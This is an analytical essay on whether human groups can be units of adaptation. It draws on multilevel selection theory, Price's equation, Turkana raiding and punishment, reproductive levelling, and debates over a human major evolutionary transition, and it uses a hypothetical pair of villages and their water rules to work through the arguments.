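Clarke concludes in *Adaptation, multilevel selection and organismality* that neither side has made a logical mistake. Both agree that adaptation at a level requires selection at that level, and both are willing to measure selection with Price's equation. They disagree about how much selection may remain at the level below. Gardner and Grafen, who want adaptations to share a single purpose, allow none or a negligible amount. Sober and Wilson, who want room for adaptations at different levels to conflict,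 allow anything under half of the total, as Clarke reads them.

Clarke finds a problem with each account. Gardner and Grafen have to use "adaptation" in two senses, one for the product of selection at a particular level and one for the product of all selection on individuals combined. On Sober and Wilson's account, groups can have adaptations without being organisms. To become organisms, these groups also need functional organization, whose origin Sober and Wilson don't explain.

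Neither limit is easy to apply. Nobody has said how weak within-group selection must be to count as negligible, and a limit of one half can mislead when applied to a single generation. The cooperators in the last section became more common at first and then declined. Sober and Wilson's other test, based on where the population settles, avoids that mistake.

Clarke seems right that the choice of word is partly a convention, but the two conventions support different inferences. If Eastbank's water turns are a group adaptation in Sober and Wilson's sense, we know why that one custom spread, but we can't predict the village's marriage rules by working out what would be best for Eastbank. Under Gardner and Grafen's conditions, such predictions become reasonable. Clarke similarly notes that biologists count a pig once and ignore its millions of cells because what is good for the pig is good for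 the cells. Whether a group's members compete is a matter of fact, and if they do, biologists can't treat the group this way.

The dispute over policing may also cover fewer cases than it seems to. Gardner and Grafen's definition rules out only the policing that first ended competition within the group. Suppose that fines have already made all households in Eastbank equally successful, and that a more efficient way of watching the sluices then spreads because villages that use it do better. That improvement would seem to qualify as a group adaptation under their definition.

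Gardner and Grafen allow that the theory might apply more widely if groups were treated as maximizing something different. Altruism once seemed to seriously challenge the view that individuals maximize their own success, and inclusive fitness solved the problem by changing what individuals were supposed to maximize. An equivalent measure for groups might make sense of groups with some internal conflict, but in 2009 it had not yet been developed.

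### From genes to customs

The proofs use Price's equation and don't depend on DNA. The equation also applies to learned traits, so we can try to translate the theorem into cultural terms. The translation below is an inference from the genetic models.

Customs would replace genes and learners would replace offspring, so a village's success would be the number of people who get their customs from its members. El Mouden, André and colleagues note in *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour* that researchers don't generally agree on how to define fitness, relatedness or altruism for culture, and they offer a framework based on Price's equation. Lewens (2024) is more doubtful about highly formal approaches in *Cultural Selection* because of how culture reproduces.

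The translation changes what the group is supposed to maximize. A village that maximized its cultural success would spread its customs as widely as possible, which might not give it good harvests or healthy children. If Eastbank spreads its customs by founding daughter villages, it will usually have good harvests and healthy children too. But a poor village could also spread its customs by sending teachers all over the valley.

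A village would be culturally clonal if everyone in it had learned the same version of every custom that affects success. Teaching and conformity might come close to this for a single custom, but even in the more favourable of Boyd and colleagues' two simulations, about a fifth of the variation remained within groups. Specialization makes cultural clonality harder to achieve, because a smith and a potter know different things, whereas a skin cell and a liver cell carry nearly the same genes. A village with many trades would be clonal only if everyone learned all the trades and then took up whichever one was needed. Members of a culturally uniform village would also still differ genetically, so selection on genes could continue within it.

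Repression of competition would mean that no member of the village could expect to pass on customs to more people than any other member. Equal harvests wouldn't guarantee this, because everyone might still copy the more charming of two equally rich households. People commonly choose whom to learn from by success or prestige, so the village would have to equalize influence as well as wealth. A weaker condition is enough for a single custom. If people who take turns with water are copied as much as neighbours who don't, there is no selection within the village on that custom. But meeting this condition for one custom doesn't justify treating the whole village as a maximizer.

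Culture may solve the wasps' problem more easily than genes, because complementary roles don't have to become common separately before they are useful together. A village meeting can appoint a guard and a forager on the same day. Families who found a daughter village can take both roles with them, and Westbank can copy the whole arrangement at once.

Twyman and Gardner's unrelated queen has a cultural counterpart too. Suppose that Eastbank's canal works well because of tricks that only the ditch-diggers know, while daughter villages learn everything from the elders. Eastbank will found more villages than its rivals, but the new villages won't inherit the tricks. Selection among villages can spread the diggers' tricks only if what the elders teach is related to what the diggers do.

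Two assumptions of the theorem fit culture badly. The first is faithful inheritance. People revise what they have learned, so customs can change even when all villages are equally successful, and the correspondences would then describe only part of the change. The second is that a group's success doesn't depend on what other groups are like, apart from an adjustment that keeps the total population constant. When villages fight, the best way to organize one may depend on whether its neighbours have walls, so there may be no single best phenotype for selection to approach. Copying raises the same problem, since Westbank's farmers will judge Eastbank's canal against the other canals they can see.

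There doesn't seem to be a published proof of a cultural version of Gardner and Grafen's result. A narrow version should be easy to prove, because their algebra would need little more than new labels if people copied perfectly, villages were isolated and everyone had equal influence. A version that covered real villages would have to allow for people changing their minds and for one village's success depending on its neighbours.

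## What keeps members from competing against their own group

Gardner and Grafen's theorem holds for groups whose members can't gain an advantage over one another. In most human groups people can gain an advantage, but only within limits that others set. These limits include fines, beatings, and rules for dividing meat. The mildest are norms that nobody gains by breaking.

### Stable norms

Suppose that each day every household on the river shares a sluice with a random neighbour, and either takes turns or grabs what it can. Two turn-takers get 6 each. Two grabbers spill water and quarrel, and get 4 each. A grabber who meets a turn-taker would get 7, but the turn-taker fines him 4, leaving him with 3. The turn-taker gets 1, after losing water and spending effort to collect the fine.

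| Household's own choice | Neighbour takes turns | Neighbour grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Take turns | 6 | 1 |
| Grab | 3 | 4 |

In Eastbank, where everyone takes turns, a household that starts grabbing falls from 6 to 3. In Westbank, where everyone grabs, a household that starts taking turns falls from 4 to 1. Both customs are stable, although Westbank would be better off with Eastbank's. Taking turns pays better only when more than half the village does it.

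Now suppose that one household in twenty breaks the local custom in each village, and that households win followers in proportion to their harvests. After one round, turn-takers have gone from 95% to 97.3% of Eastbank and from 5% to 1.6% of Westbank. With these numbers, the changes inside the villages cancel when weighted by each village's growth, so the within-group part of Price's equation is zero. Turn-takers still rise from 50% to 58.6% of the valley, because Eastbank grows faster. In the earlier example, cooperators became less common inside both groups. Here, selection inside the villages keeps them different, and competition between villages can then favour the better custom with almost no opposing selection inside them.

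Handley and Mathew's *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (2020) applies the same logic to cattle theft. One population forbids stealing from anyone who shares its norms, and another protects only relatives. Someone in the second population who adopts the first rule loses out unless he moves to the first population or a majority of his own switches with him. If groups have competed over norms like these, people should cooperate most readily with those who share their norms.

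To test this, Handley and Mathew questioned 759 people from four herding peoples of northern Kenya, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana. They measured cultural differences with 49 norms and willingness to cooperate with 16 short stories about someone who could help or harm another person. When the cultural F_ST between two groups rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that a person endorsed the cooperative choice fell by nearly half. Differences in norms about raiding had the strongest effect.

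However, F_ST was also strongly correlated with the distance between groups (0.93), which makes the two hard to separate. Handley and Mathew reply that differences in raiding norms were less correlated with distance and still predicted cooperation best. The Rendille are an exception. They are few and militarily weak, and they were more willing to cooperate with the stronger Samburu than with another Rendille clan. Handley and Mathew suspect that elders may have discussed and agreed on this policy, in which case competition between groups need not have produced it.

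The argument from stable norms applies to each norm separately. Suppose Eastbank also expects every family to spend more on a wedding than the last family did. A family that refuses can't find matches for its children, so nobody gains by spending less, and the custom costs each household 1. Eastbank still gets 5 against Westbank's 4, and its daughter villages will take both customs downstream. The wedding custom is as stable as the water turns, but it makes households compete harder with each other.

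Even two useful customs can clash. Under one, the young men might guard the upper canal in the dry season, while under another they go to market in the same weeks. Each custom could have spread because it helped villages that lacked the other. Eastbank would then have both customs but no plan for reconciling them.

### Punishment after a raid

In the sluice example, the fine keeps households taking turns. Without it, a grabber among turn-takers would get 7 instead of 6, and turn-taking would collapse. But collecting the fine takes effort, and households that leave it to others do better, as in Sober and Wilson's example of punishment. The review *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* calls this the "second-order free-rider problem".

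In a small group, a punisher may gain enough from other people's better behaviour to make up for the trouble of punishing. Boyd and Richerson, in *Large-scale cooperation in small-scale foraging societies*, argue that this gain can't be enough in a battle with 300 fighters. One man who hangs back hardly changes the chance of victory, but whoever punishes him bears the full burden of doing so. They cite an estimate that this problem can matter in warfare with only about three dozen people.

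The Turkana, who number about a million and have traditionally had no central authority, raid other peoples' cattle in parties of several hundred. Most men in a party aren't relatives or daily companions, and each runs about a 1% risk of dying. *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in pre-state warfare* (Mathew and Boyd, 2011) examines why they go. During nine and a half months of fieldwork, Mathew recruited nomadic herdsmen who were visiting a town near the ethnic border, because raids made the surrounding settlements too dangerous for research.

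The news report *Study of East African group suggests punishment could sustain large-scale cooperation* (2011) says that Mathew and Boyd interviewed 118 men and collected accounts of 88 recent raids. At least one man deserted in 43% of the raids, and somebody fought badly enough to deserve punishment in 45%. The community decides the penalty, which can be a fine or a beating. The other men usually tie the offender to a tree for a beating.

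A very small share of deserters could produce a desertion in 43% of raids. If parties had 300 men and each man decided independently, about one deserter in 530 men would be enough. Friends probably leave together, so the true share of deserters may be higher, but most men evidently stay.

The report concludes that fear of punishment alone appears to be enough to keep members from competing against their own group. Mathew and Boyd say only that punishment sustains cooperation "at least in part". Their reading is safer because they had no comparison group of Turkana without beatings, and the men also stand to win cattle.

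*How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society* (Mathew 2017) examines who punishes people who don't punish. Mathew told Turkana adults stories about a warrior who sees another man act as a coward. In some versions he punishes the coward, and in others he does nothing, goes too far or beats an innocent man. Listeners disapproved of the warrior who did nothing far more than of the one who punished properly. They disapproved even more of the one who went too far or beat an innocent man. They were also more likely to think a punishment wrong if the warrior had acted without consulting the others.

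This last finding fits a prediction in *Punishment*, an article on the purposes punishment can serve. People should be less willing to cooperate after being punished if they suspect the punisher is a rival trying to put them down. A man is less likely to mistake a beating for a personal attack if his age mates have agreed on it.

But nobody told Mathew of a real case in which the Turkana had punished someone for failing to punish. She suggests that such failures may be rare or hard to notice, or that milder consequences are enough. The sluice example shows why milder consequences might be enough. Suppose a turn-taker saves 1 each time they let a grabber off. When one household in twenty grabs, leniency saves only 0.05 a day on average, whereas switching from turn-taking to grabbing would leave a household 2.7 worse off. A few cold looks could cancel out a gain of 0.05. If half the village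 grabbed, leniency would save 0.5, and cold looks might no longer be enough.

Competition between groups could also give punishers the advantage when they lose this little by punishing, but it may not be needed. In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) argue that modest punishment can produce much cooperation without group selection.

Punishment, whatever maintains it, restrains only what people regard as an offence. The Turkana punish cowardice, desertion, adultery and the like. This doesn't give every man the same number of cattle or children, so herdsmen can still outdo one another in most ways.

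### Sharing the meat

Some customs reduce the rewards of success instead of forbidding particular acts. If hunters have to share their catch with the whole camp, a good hunter's children eat only a little better than everyone else's. Monogamy limits a successful man to one wife at a time. Bowles (2006), in *Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism*, calls such customs reproductive levelling and asks whether they could have helped genes for altruism spread.

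In his model an altruist gives up a fraction c of the usual number of surviving offspring. The group pools a share t of everyone's gains and divides it equally, which shrinks the altruist's disadvantage to (1 − t)c. In each generation a group faces a contest for survival with probability k. Groups that lose vanish, and groups that win double in size and settle the empty land. A group made up only of altruists is more likely to survive a contest than a group without any, and λ is the difference between the two probabilities. In large groups, altruism spreads if

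F_ST / (1 − F_ST) > (1 − t)c / (2kλ)

The left side measures how much groups differ genetically, and the right side compares the altruist's cost with the benefit to the group.

Bowles collected 13 estimates of F_ST from recent foraging peoples, with a median of 0.076. He set t at two thirds, based on how foragers share food. War accounted for about 13% of deaths in the archaeological data and 15% in studies of living foragers. He calculated that fighting at this level would have the same effect as a decisive contest every five to seven generations, and he used the lower rate, setting k at one seventh. There is no way to estimate λ, so he tried ½ and 1.

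With these figures and λ at ½, altruism can spread if it reduces an individual's usual number of offspring by less than about 3.5%. Without levelling, the limit is about 1.2%. If competition within groups were completely repressed (t = 1), this reduction would drop out of the formula, and any genetic difference between groups would be enough for altruism to spread.

The genetic estimate is the weakest part. Handley and Mathew report that critics consider Bowles's F_ST inflated, and they cite a recent analysis of 27 neighbouring ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in which the largest value was 0.002. At that value, the formula's limit falls below 0.1%, even with levelling. Present-day ethnic groups may be a poor guide to Ice Age bands, but if the true value was close to 0.002, only altruism that required very little sacrifice could have spread this way. Bowles warns that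 his estimates are subject to substantial error and do not prove that a genetic disposition to altruism exists.

Bowles treats the levelling in the model as a custom that each member does best to follow. In a commentary quoted in Scientific American's *Love Thy Neighbor Evolved Out of Vicious Competition*, Robert Boyd wrote that levelling could reasonably explain why altruism is stable, but questioned whether it could explain how altruism began.

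Even on Bowles's main estimate, a third of the difference between members remains. The estimate is also about food, because he could not measure most other kinds of levelling. A hunter who gives away two thirds of his meat might still have more children than his neighbours, perhaps because he is so generous.

### Everyone against the bully

Sharing rules don't last if the strongest man can ignore them. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that in egalitarian societies the followers jointly dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. Apes form coalitions too, but according to *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, these mostly maintain or change the dominance hierarchy, and the ones that flatten it are small and short-lived. Most known hunter-gatherers, by contrast, have weak leaders who help the group reach a consensus.

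Richerson and Boyd (1999), in *Complex Societies*, describe the limits on a chief's power among the Blackfeet, bison hunters of the northwestern Plains. A chief could guide a discussion but couldn't give orders. If his judgement failed, people began to listen to someone else, and a family that disliked its band could join another.

Such equality may help a group in war. In *A model for warfare in stratified small-scale societies* (Pandit, Pradhan and van Schaik, 2017), men join an attack only if they expect to gain from it. Other things being equal, egalitarian groups tend to defeat more despotic ones, even when the despotic group is stronger. The winners absorb the losers and impose their own way of dividing the rewards, so in the model equality can spread by conquest.

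A coalition that restrains bullies does not necessarily resolve other conflicts within the group. The Gebusi of New Guinea were highly egalitarian, but when marriage exchanges between families failed, nobody could settle the dispute, and accusations of witchcraft and then executions followed. By the time Europeans arrived, the Gebusi were few and declining because neighbours who could resolve such disputes were raiding and absorbing them.

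Levelling can also shift competition from wealth to prestige. Once the Blackfeet had horses, some men became rich, and those who lent horses and food to the poor earned great respect. Lending narrowed the gap in wealth but widened the gap in prestige. This may still have been a step towards equality in the number of children men had, but it could make their success in passing on customs less equal, because people tend to copy those they respect.

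### How honeybees do it

In honeybee colonies with a queen, workers lay roughly 7% of the male eggs, yet only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son, according to the entomologist Kirk Visscher. A worker's egg is therefore only 1% to 2% as likely as a queen's egg to become an adult. Some worker-laid eggs may die anyway, but policing by other workers accounts for most of the loss.

When the Turkana beat a man, they punish a particular act and leave his family alone. Policing bees destroy a worker's offspring, so it hardly matters how she might have gained an advantage over her sisters. No human institution comes close to this, since an equivalent would have to ensure that 999 of every 1,000 boys in a town had the same mother.

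### Crude superorganisms

Richerson and Boyd call complex human societies crude superorganisms. They point out that people have nothing like the sterility of worker insects to stop loyalty to family and friends from undermining loyalty to the larger group. They argue that humans have ancient social instincts, shared with other primates, for dealing with relatives and friends, and newer ones for living in tribes. They think states, which are only about 5,000 years old, are too recent for a third set to have evolved. *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene* (Richerson and Boyd 2001) describes the "work-arounds" that let people with tribal instincts live in societies of millions.

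Command is the bluntest way to keep members from competing against their own group. A large society needs police, because otherwise individuals, families and gangs would seize the benefits of cooperation. But the police can do the same, so they need policing too, and Richerson and Boyd note that this never works perfectly. Leaders of complex societies always end up with more than an equal share. Force alone can't hold a society together, partly because subjects rebel and partly because rulers have to cooperate among themselves to use it.

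Nested leadership makes command more bearable. A general deals mostly with the few officers just below him, each of them deals with a few more, and so on down to the sergeant, whose squad is about the size of a group of hunters. At every level people follow someone they know. But each level also adds a person who may be brutal or incompetent, or want something different from his superiors. Where birth or class decides who can rise, the army wastes its natural leaders and makes them resentful.

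Symbols such as badges and uniforms can make a few thousand strangers feel like a tribe. Armies use them most heavily for units of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 men. But a unit with its own tribal loyalty can also act against the army, for example by arranging an unofficial truce with the enemy in the opposite trench. Departments of a firm can also protect themselves at the firm's expense. On a larger scale, Richerson and Boyd blame revived ethnic loyalties for the break-up of Yugoslavia.

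Leaders can also exploit these loyalties for their own political ends, while warriors take the risks. ACCORD's *From Cattle Raids to Violence*, which analyses a massacre at Baragoi in northern Kenya, argues that politicians and the educated elite do much to fuel the violence that accompanies cattle raids there.

The work-arounds function best when people believe that the rules are tolerably fair. Richerson and Boyd say that Roman law and China's Confucian system lasted longer than regimes that relied mainly on force. But powerful people usually have more say over the rules, and a belief in the natural superiority of an elite can make exploitation seem proper. An unfair rule can be just as stable as a fair one. If the law reserves the best land for officials' families, a farmer who ploughs it anyway only gets into trouble with the police, much as a lone turn-taker in Westbank only loses water.

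Competition with other societies should eliminate some of these rules, since a society that wastes its talent or provokes rebellions is easier to defeat. Richerson and Boyd think this has happened slowly. Larger societies generally had more soldiers and wealth, so they could win despite clumsy institutions, and their institutions improved more slowly than they grew.

### How close do people come?

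Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* (2022) calls human evolution a full-fledged major transition, an event like the one that turned single cells into animals. It also says that the transition was incomplete and that human groups are much less unified than bodies or beehives. The second judgement fits the evidence much better.

Human groups can almost completely repress competition among their members in one activity at a time. During a raid, a Turkana warrior has little to gain by running away, and in a strict enough village no household profits by stealing water. Monks in a celibate monastery all have the same number of children, zero, though they may still compete for offices and pupils. But no known human group equalizes wealth, children and influence at once, and a person who can't get ahead in one of them can usually try another.

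## Whether societies reproduce and inherit well enough to accumulate adaptations

Suppose every household in Eastbank had the same wealth, influence and number of children, which no known human group has achieved. Selection could then act on the village as a whole. Its effect would depend on how many villages compete, how often new villages replace old ones, and how closely new villages resemble their parent villages.

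### A water system with five parts

Suppose Eastbank's water system consists of a schedule, a lock on each sluice, a watchman, a scale of fines and a rule that the far fields get water first in a dry year. Probably nobody thought of all five at once. More plausibly, villages added one part at a time, and villages with better versions left more successors. Biologists explain complex organs in much the same way.

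This search goes faster with many villages. Suppose each village tries one change to its water rules per generation, and one change in fifty is an improvement. Among 200 villages, about four will find an improvement each generation, while those that made a bad change tend to fail. A single village would wait about fifty generations for its first improvement, or 1,250 years at 25 years per generation. It would also have no neighbours to show it which changes were mistakes.

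The improvements then have to survive the founding of new villages. Suppose that villages with the full system found 1.5 daughter villages for every one that other villages found, and that settlers copy each of the system's five parts correctly 90% of the time. They copy all five correctly with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59. Villages with the full system then leave only 1.5 × 0.59 = 0.89 complete copies for every daughter of an ordinary village, so the system becomes rarer despite its advantage. If settlers copy each part correctly 95% of the time, the figure rises to 1.16 and the system spreads. With ten parts instead of five, the figure falls to 0.90 even at 95% accuracy, and the system becomes rarer again.

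So a more complex system needs more accurate inheritance. People can correct copying errors. For example, settlers who have forgotten the fines can walk back upstream and ask what they were.

### Lasting, growing and reproducing

*Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality* (McShea, 2023) distinguishes three modes of selection. In the persistence mode, one thing outlasts others, like a microbe that can survive harsh conditions as a dormant cyst. In the growth mode, one thing takes over resources by getting bigger, as when one aspen clone spreads across a hillside faster than another. In the reproductive mode, individuals with some advantage leave more surviving offspring.

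All organisms undergo all three, but McShea credits reproduction with producing complex adaptations. Every offspring is a new trial, and a population runs a huge number of trials at once. A useful mutation in one stem of an aspen can spread only as fast as that stem grows. An individual that merely persists can improve only through lucky changes in itself.

Suppose Eastbank prospers and grows from 200 people to 2,000. Ten times as many people now live by its rules, but the valley still has only two sets of rules, Eastbank's and Westbank's. If Eastbank instead founds nine villages of 200 people each, the same number of people live by its rules, but they are spread across ten villages that can each try something different.

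McShea thinks human societies mostly persist and grow. They sometimes split or send out colonies, as Western states have done in the past few centuries, but he suspects most have had no daughter societies. His view seems more convincing for states than for farming villages. The settlers who carried water rules downstream in Bali founded new communities, and a valley can hold many of them.

The other routes by which customs spread look less like reproduction. A village that takes in the survivors of a defeated neighbour, or attracts migrants, persists and grows without producing a new village. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, who argued in 2024 that selection between groups played only a minor part in human adaptation, compares such growth to that of a tree, which isn't fitter just because it has more cells.

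### Clans and languages in New Guinea

The best-known figures on how often groups fail come from Soltis, Boyd and Richerson's *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), which Peter Turchin summarizes in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. Between 1.6% and 31.3% of groups disappeared per generation, depending on the people, with a median of 16.7%. The Mae Enga of the New Guinea highlands lost 18% of their clans every 25 years. Typically, a clan disappeared when it lost a war and most of its members scattered to relatives in other clans.

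These rates lie behind the estimate of 500 to 1,000 years for one custom to spread, and a simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose clans without the custom disappear at the median rate, clans with it never disappear, and the survivors fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.167), or 1.2, in each generation. To go from 10% of clans to 90%, that ratio has to rise from 1:9 to 9:1, which is 81-fold:

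ln 81 / ln 1.2 ≈ 24 generations ≈ 600 years

This takes about 290 years at the highest observed rate and about 6,800 at the lowest. Complete protection is a generous assumption. If the custom only halves the risk, the spread takes about 1,150 years at the median rate.

Five customs need not take five times as long to spread as one, because the second can start to spread before the first has reached every clan. But if each is useful only where the previous one is already common, all five would take about 3,000 years. States have existed for only about 5,000 years. In that time, group extinction could have spread a few simple customs among them, but it is unlikely to have spread a long series of improvements that each built on the last.

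Even these rates measure only the opportunity for selection. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) acknowledge in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* that the New Guinea cases reveal little about which customs competition might have favoured. A clan could have lost because it was small or because its best fighters were ill that year.

Turchin adds that the clans that fought each other belonged to the same language group, so they probably shared much of their culture. Whole language groups rarely disappeared, which is why New Guinea still has more than 1,000 languages. He concludes that cultural group selection there was very weak, although by one estimate war killed 35% of Mae Enga men. He contrasts New Guinea with the Eurasian steppe, where speakers of Iranian, Turkic and Mongolic languages, and later Russian, spread over thousands of kilometres and displaced other languages.

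Sterelny finds a similar mismatch among foragers. Bands of a few dozen people live together and could compete, but families move between them so easily that the bands differ little in culture. Language groups do differ, but they don't act as units and hardly compete. A band also has few rivals, and bands take a long time to die out or divide. Yet foragers seem to have adapted quickly to new conditions, so Sterelny thinks a faster process produced most of the adaptation.

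This argument is weaker for settled villages, which have firmer boundaries. It also depends on the custom in question. If people strongly favoured whatever worked better locally, as in Boyd and colleagues' simulation, bands might have kept different rules for sharing meat even while their members swapped songs and tools freely.

### Are societies becoming individuals?

An evolutionary transition in individuality turns formerly independent units into parts of a new unit that itself reproduces and undergoes selection. Waring and Wood (2021) argue in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* that humans are going through one. They think culture is replacing genes as the main way people inherit solutions to problems. Because culture tends to belong to groups, they expect this change to also shift adaptation from the person to the group.

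Their case begins with speed. In a later preprint, Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, compare genes and culture using a formula from animal breeding:

ΔZ = h²S / G

Here ΔZ is the rate at which a trait changes, h² is the share of its variation that people inherit, and S is how far selection shifts the trait in one generation. G is the length of a generation, which is the time between a parent's birth and a child's for genes, and the time between learning something and passing it on for culture. If h² and S are equal for both, a custom passed on after one year can change 25 times as fast as a gene passed on after 25 years.

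Culture can therefore solve a problem before genes have time to respond. Surgeons deliver babies by Caesarean section, for instance, so natural selection no longer removes every gene that makes birth dangerous. Waring and Wood point out that many such solutions depend on groups, since running a hospital takes many people.

Culture has a short generation time when we measure how quickly one person teaches a custom to another. For villages adapting as wholes, the relevant generation time, G, is the time between a village's founding and the founding of its daughter village, which may be a century. A song can pass between villages in an afternoon without the villages reproducing any faster. The speed of culture is good evidence that the way people inherit things has changed, but much weaker evidence that groups are becoming individuals.

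Waring and Wood also propose two measures of how far the transition has gone. One is the share of people's traits that culture determines rather than genes. The other is the share of the variation in individual fitness that lies between groups:

T_ω = σ²_group / σ²_total

Suppose households in Eastbank raise three children on average and those in Westbank raise two, with a variance of 1 within each village. If the villages are equally large, the variance between them is 0.25 out of a total of 1.25, so T_ω is 0.2. If new rules then reduce the variance within each village to 0.05, T_ω rises to 0.83. Households in each village would be much closer to the shared fate that Gardner and Grafen's theorem requires. But neither village would have founded another, so T_ω could approach 1 even if societies never reproduced.

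Waring and Wood think humans have only recently entered the last of the transition's three stages, in which cultural solutions routinely forestall genetic ones. On their account, groups would reproduce as groups only at the end of the transition, once their institutions controlled who had children. The University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, which announced their 2025 paper in *BioScience*, likewise puts societal "superorganisms" in the far future, if the transition ever finishes. Their account of present-day societies is closer to McShea's than it first appears.

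Yohay Carmel (2023) looked for signs of a transition in recorded history instead. His criteria were the size of societies, specialization among their members and inseparability, meaning that members can't survive outside the whole. He traced steps from forager bands through early farming settlements, small cities such as Jericho, Mesopotamian city-states and the first kingdoms to empires. He more tentatively proposed a single global network as the last step.

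Societies have become larger and more specialized in most ways, and a modern city would starve without distant farms. But depending on farms doesn't make a city produce daughter cities. Each step up in scale also leaves fewer competitors. A valley may have 200 villages and a continent several empires, but there is only one global network. Even if that network is highly organized, selection among global networks can't explain why, because there has never been another one.

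Carmel also predicts that a society's control over its members should rise as the transition proceeds. David Graeber and David Wengrow cast doubt on this link by describing early cities in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine that seem to have managed with less control from above.

### What a finished transition looks like

McShea's other three doubts come from comparing human societies with groups that have become individuals, such as animal bodies and the most integrated colonies of insects and sea creatures.

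Selection can't easily turn a group into an individual if it's hard to say where the group ends. McShea counts something as an entity if its parts are better connected to one another than to things outside it, and he compares human groups to a box of chocolates that has begun to melt. Families stretch across villages, trade associations stretch across countries, and most people belong to several groups that only partly overlap.

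This objection matters less for a single custom, since Eastbank and Westbank can intermarry and still run their sluices differently. It has more force against the idea that a village is one individual in every respect, because its water users, worshippers and trading partners may be three different sets of people.

Another doubt concerns the division of labour, especially in reproduction. Colonies of bryozoans, small sea animals that live joined together, have some members that reproduce and others that feed or defend. Corals have no specialized reproducers and hardly any other division of labour. McShea cites work by Carl Simpson that found the same link between specialized reproducers and other division of labour across thousands of colonial and social species, along with a model that may explain it. In the model, a colony that starts from a large sample of its parent's members will probably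 include some defective ones, while a colony that starts from one or two dedicated reproducers will usually avoid the defects, even when they are common in the parent.

Human societies have nothing like this. Almost any small group of men and women can found a new settlement, and twenty families from Eastbank would probably include a water thief or two. People can also change jobs, whereas a liver cell never becomes a nerve cell. McShea allows that a flexible division of labour may work better than a permanent one, but a flexible division doesn't fit the earlier transitions.

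The remaining doubt is that people don't seem to have lost parts the way members of other collectives have. A single-celled organism that lives alone has parts for feeding, moving and defending itself. A cell in an animal's body has fewer internal parts because the body does most of these jobs for it. Mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria, have lost many of their genes, and some worker insects have no ovaries. Human brains may have shrunk over the past few thousand years, but McShea doesn't consider this conclusive.

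The fact that humans haven't lost organs is weaker evidence against a cultural transition than against a genetic one, because people might lose skills instead. Few city dwellers can butcher an ox or build a house, and their great-grandchildren may be able to do even less. McShea would count lost behaviours too, if anyone measured them. But these losses are reversible in a way that a worker ant's missing ovaries are not, since a city dweller could learn to butcher an ox in a few months.

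McShea concludes that human societies either have not gone far towards becoming individuals, or have gone far by a route so different that it may deserve another name.

### Traditions in place of people

If groups of people reproduce too rarely to become evolutionary individuals, perhaps sets of traditions can. Davison and Michod (2023), in *Steps to individuality in biology and culture*, apply the idea of a transition in individuality to such sets. One example is the set early humans needed to get meat from large animals, which included finding suitable stone, making tools, obtaining a carcass and cutting it up. Toolmaking is little use to people who don't know where to find stone, so a tradition that would die out alone can last as part of the set.

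Davison and Michod compare this example with the steps by which single-celled algae evolved into multicellular ones. They find groups of traditions, cooperation among them and some division of labour. They find inheritance too, because humans imitate closely, sometimes even copying steps that serve no purpose. They don't find clear reproductive specialists, or anything that regulates how many traditions a set contains. They still conclude that human culture went through a transition, which joined people and their traditions into a new "bio-cultural" individual.

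A tradition looks more like a trait than like an organism. Running is something deer do, and only the deer reproduce. Butchering is likewise something people do. Traditions that depend on each other could still evolve as a unit if people passed them on together. But that requires many separate sets of traditions, each producing copies that resemble it. Toolmakers' need for stone doesn't show that such sets exist.

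The social protocell hypothesis is an attempt to explain how societies could reproduce. It is named after the protocells that may have preceded the first true cells, membrane bubbles that grew and divided with RNA molecules inside. Davison, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *Did Human Culture Emerge in a Cultural Evolutionary Transition in Individuality?*, think that early human communities grew and divided in a similar way, carrying traditions instead of RNA. They use chimpanzees as a model. A chimpanzee community grows until quarrels get out of hand, then splits permanently into two roughly equal parts. Traditions spread easily within a community but rarely between communities, so both halves start with much the same set.

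On this view, chimpanzees never went further because better ways of cracking nuts or fishing for termites don't let one community outcompete another. Large carcasses gave early humans much more to gain from combining traditions. The hypothesis is that the first cultural individuals appeared 2 to 2.5 million years ago, and Davison and colleagues find that human culture has increasingly met the usual criteria for individuality since then.

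This is a better answer to McShea than an appeal to modern states, because it includes both reproduction and a long span of time. If a community split once a century, a million years would allow 10,000 generations of communities. But Waring and Wood cite a period of nearly two million years in which stone tools hardly changed, perhaps because early humans lacked the brains to improve them. If communities were reproducing throughout that period, their reproduction did little to improve their tools. The hypothesis also depends on communities having firm boundaries, so Sterelny's point about families moving between bands applies here.

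Even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't make a human group a superorganism. Davison and colleagues call the new individual a "sociont" and say that it consists of traditions. People remain separate individuals who live in partnership with it. A set of traditions could then have adaptations that help it last and spread, while the people who follow it still compete with one another.

### When a neighbour copies the whole system

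Westbank can adopt Eastbank's water turns within a few years, without anyone dying or moving. If that counts as reproduction, societies may reproduce far more often than McShea thinks.

But villages seldom copy each other completely. Carlos Santana and colleagues (2016) point out that less successful groups typically adopt only some of a successful group's traits, as when religions blend. Selection between groups may not explain why people adopted one trait and not another. Westbank might adopt Eastbank's schedule and fines but keep its own marriage rules, gods and headman. Its water management would then descend from Eastbank, and nearly everything else from the old Westbank.

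In that case the water system has reproduced, rather than the village. This can still be enough for a complex adaptation to evolve. If Westbank copies all five parts, changes one and does better, a third village can copy the improved version. The system then has many copies, inheritance and rapid turnover. Copying also lets a village combine a schedule from one neighbour with a way of watching the sluices from another, much as sex brings useful genes together.

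The freedom to copy one institution without the others also makes it harder for a whole village to become an individual. Its institutions may have different ancestries and may have spread for different reasons. The only pressure for the water system to fit the marriage rules is that villages where the two clash badly may do worse or be copied less. In an animal, by contrast, nearly all the genes are passed on together in a single egg, so harming the other genes usually doesn't help a gene spread.

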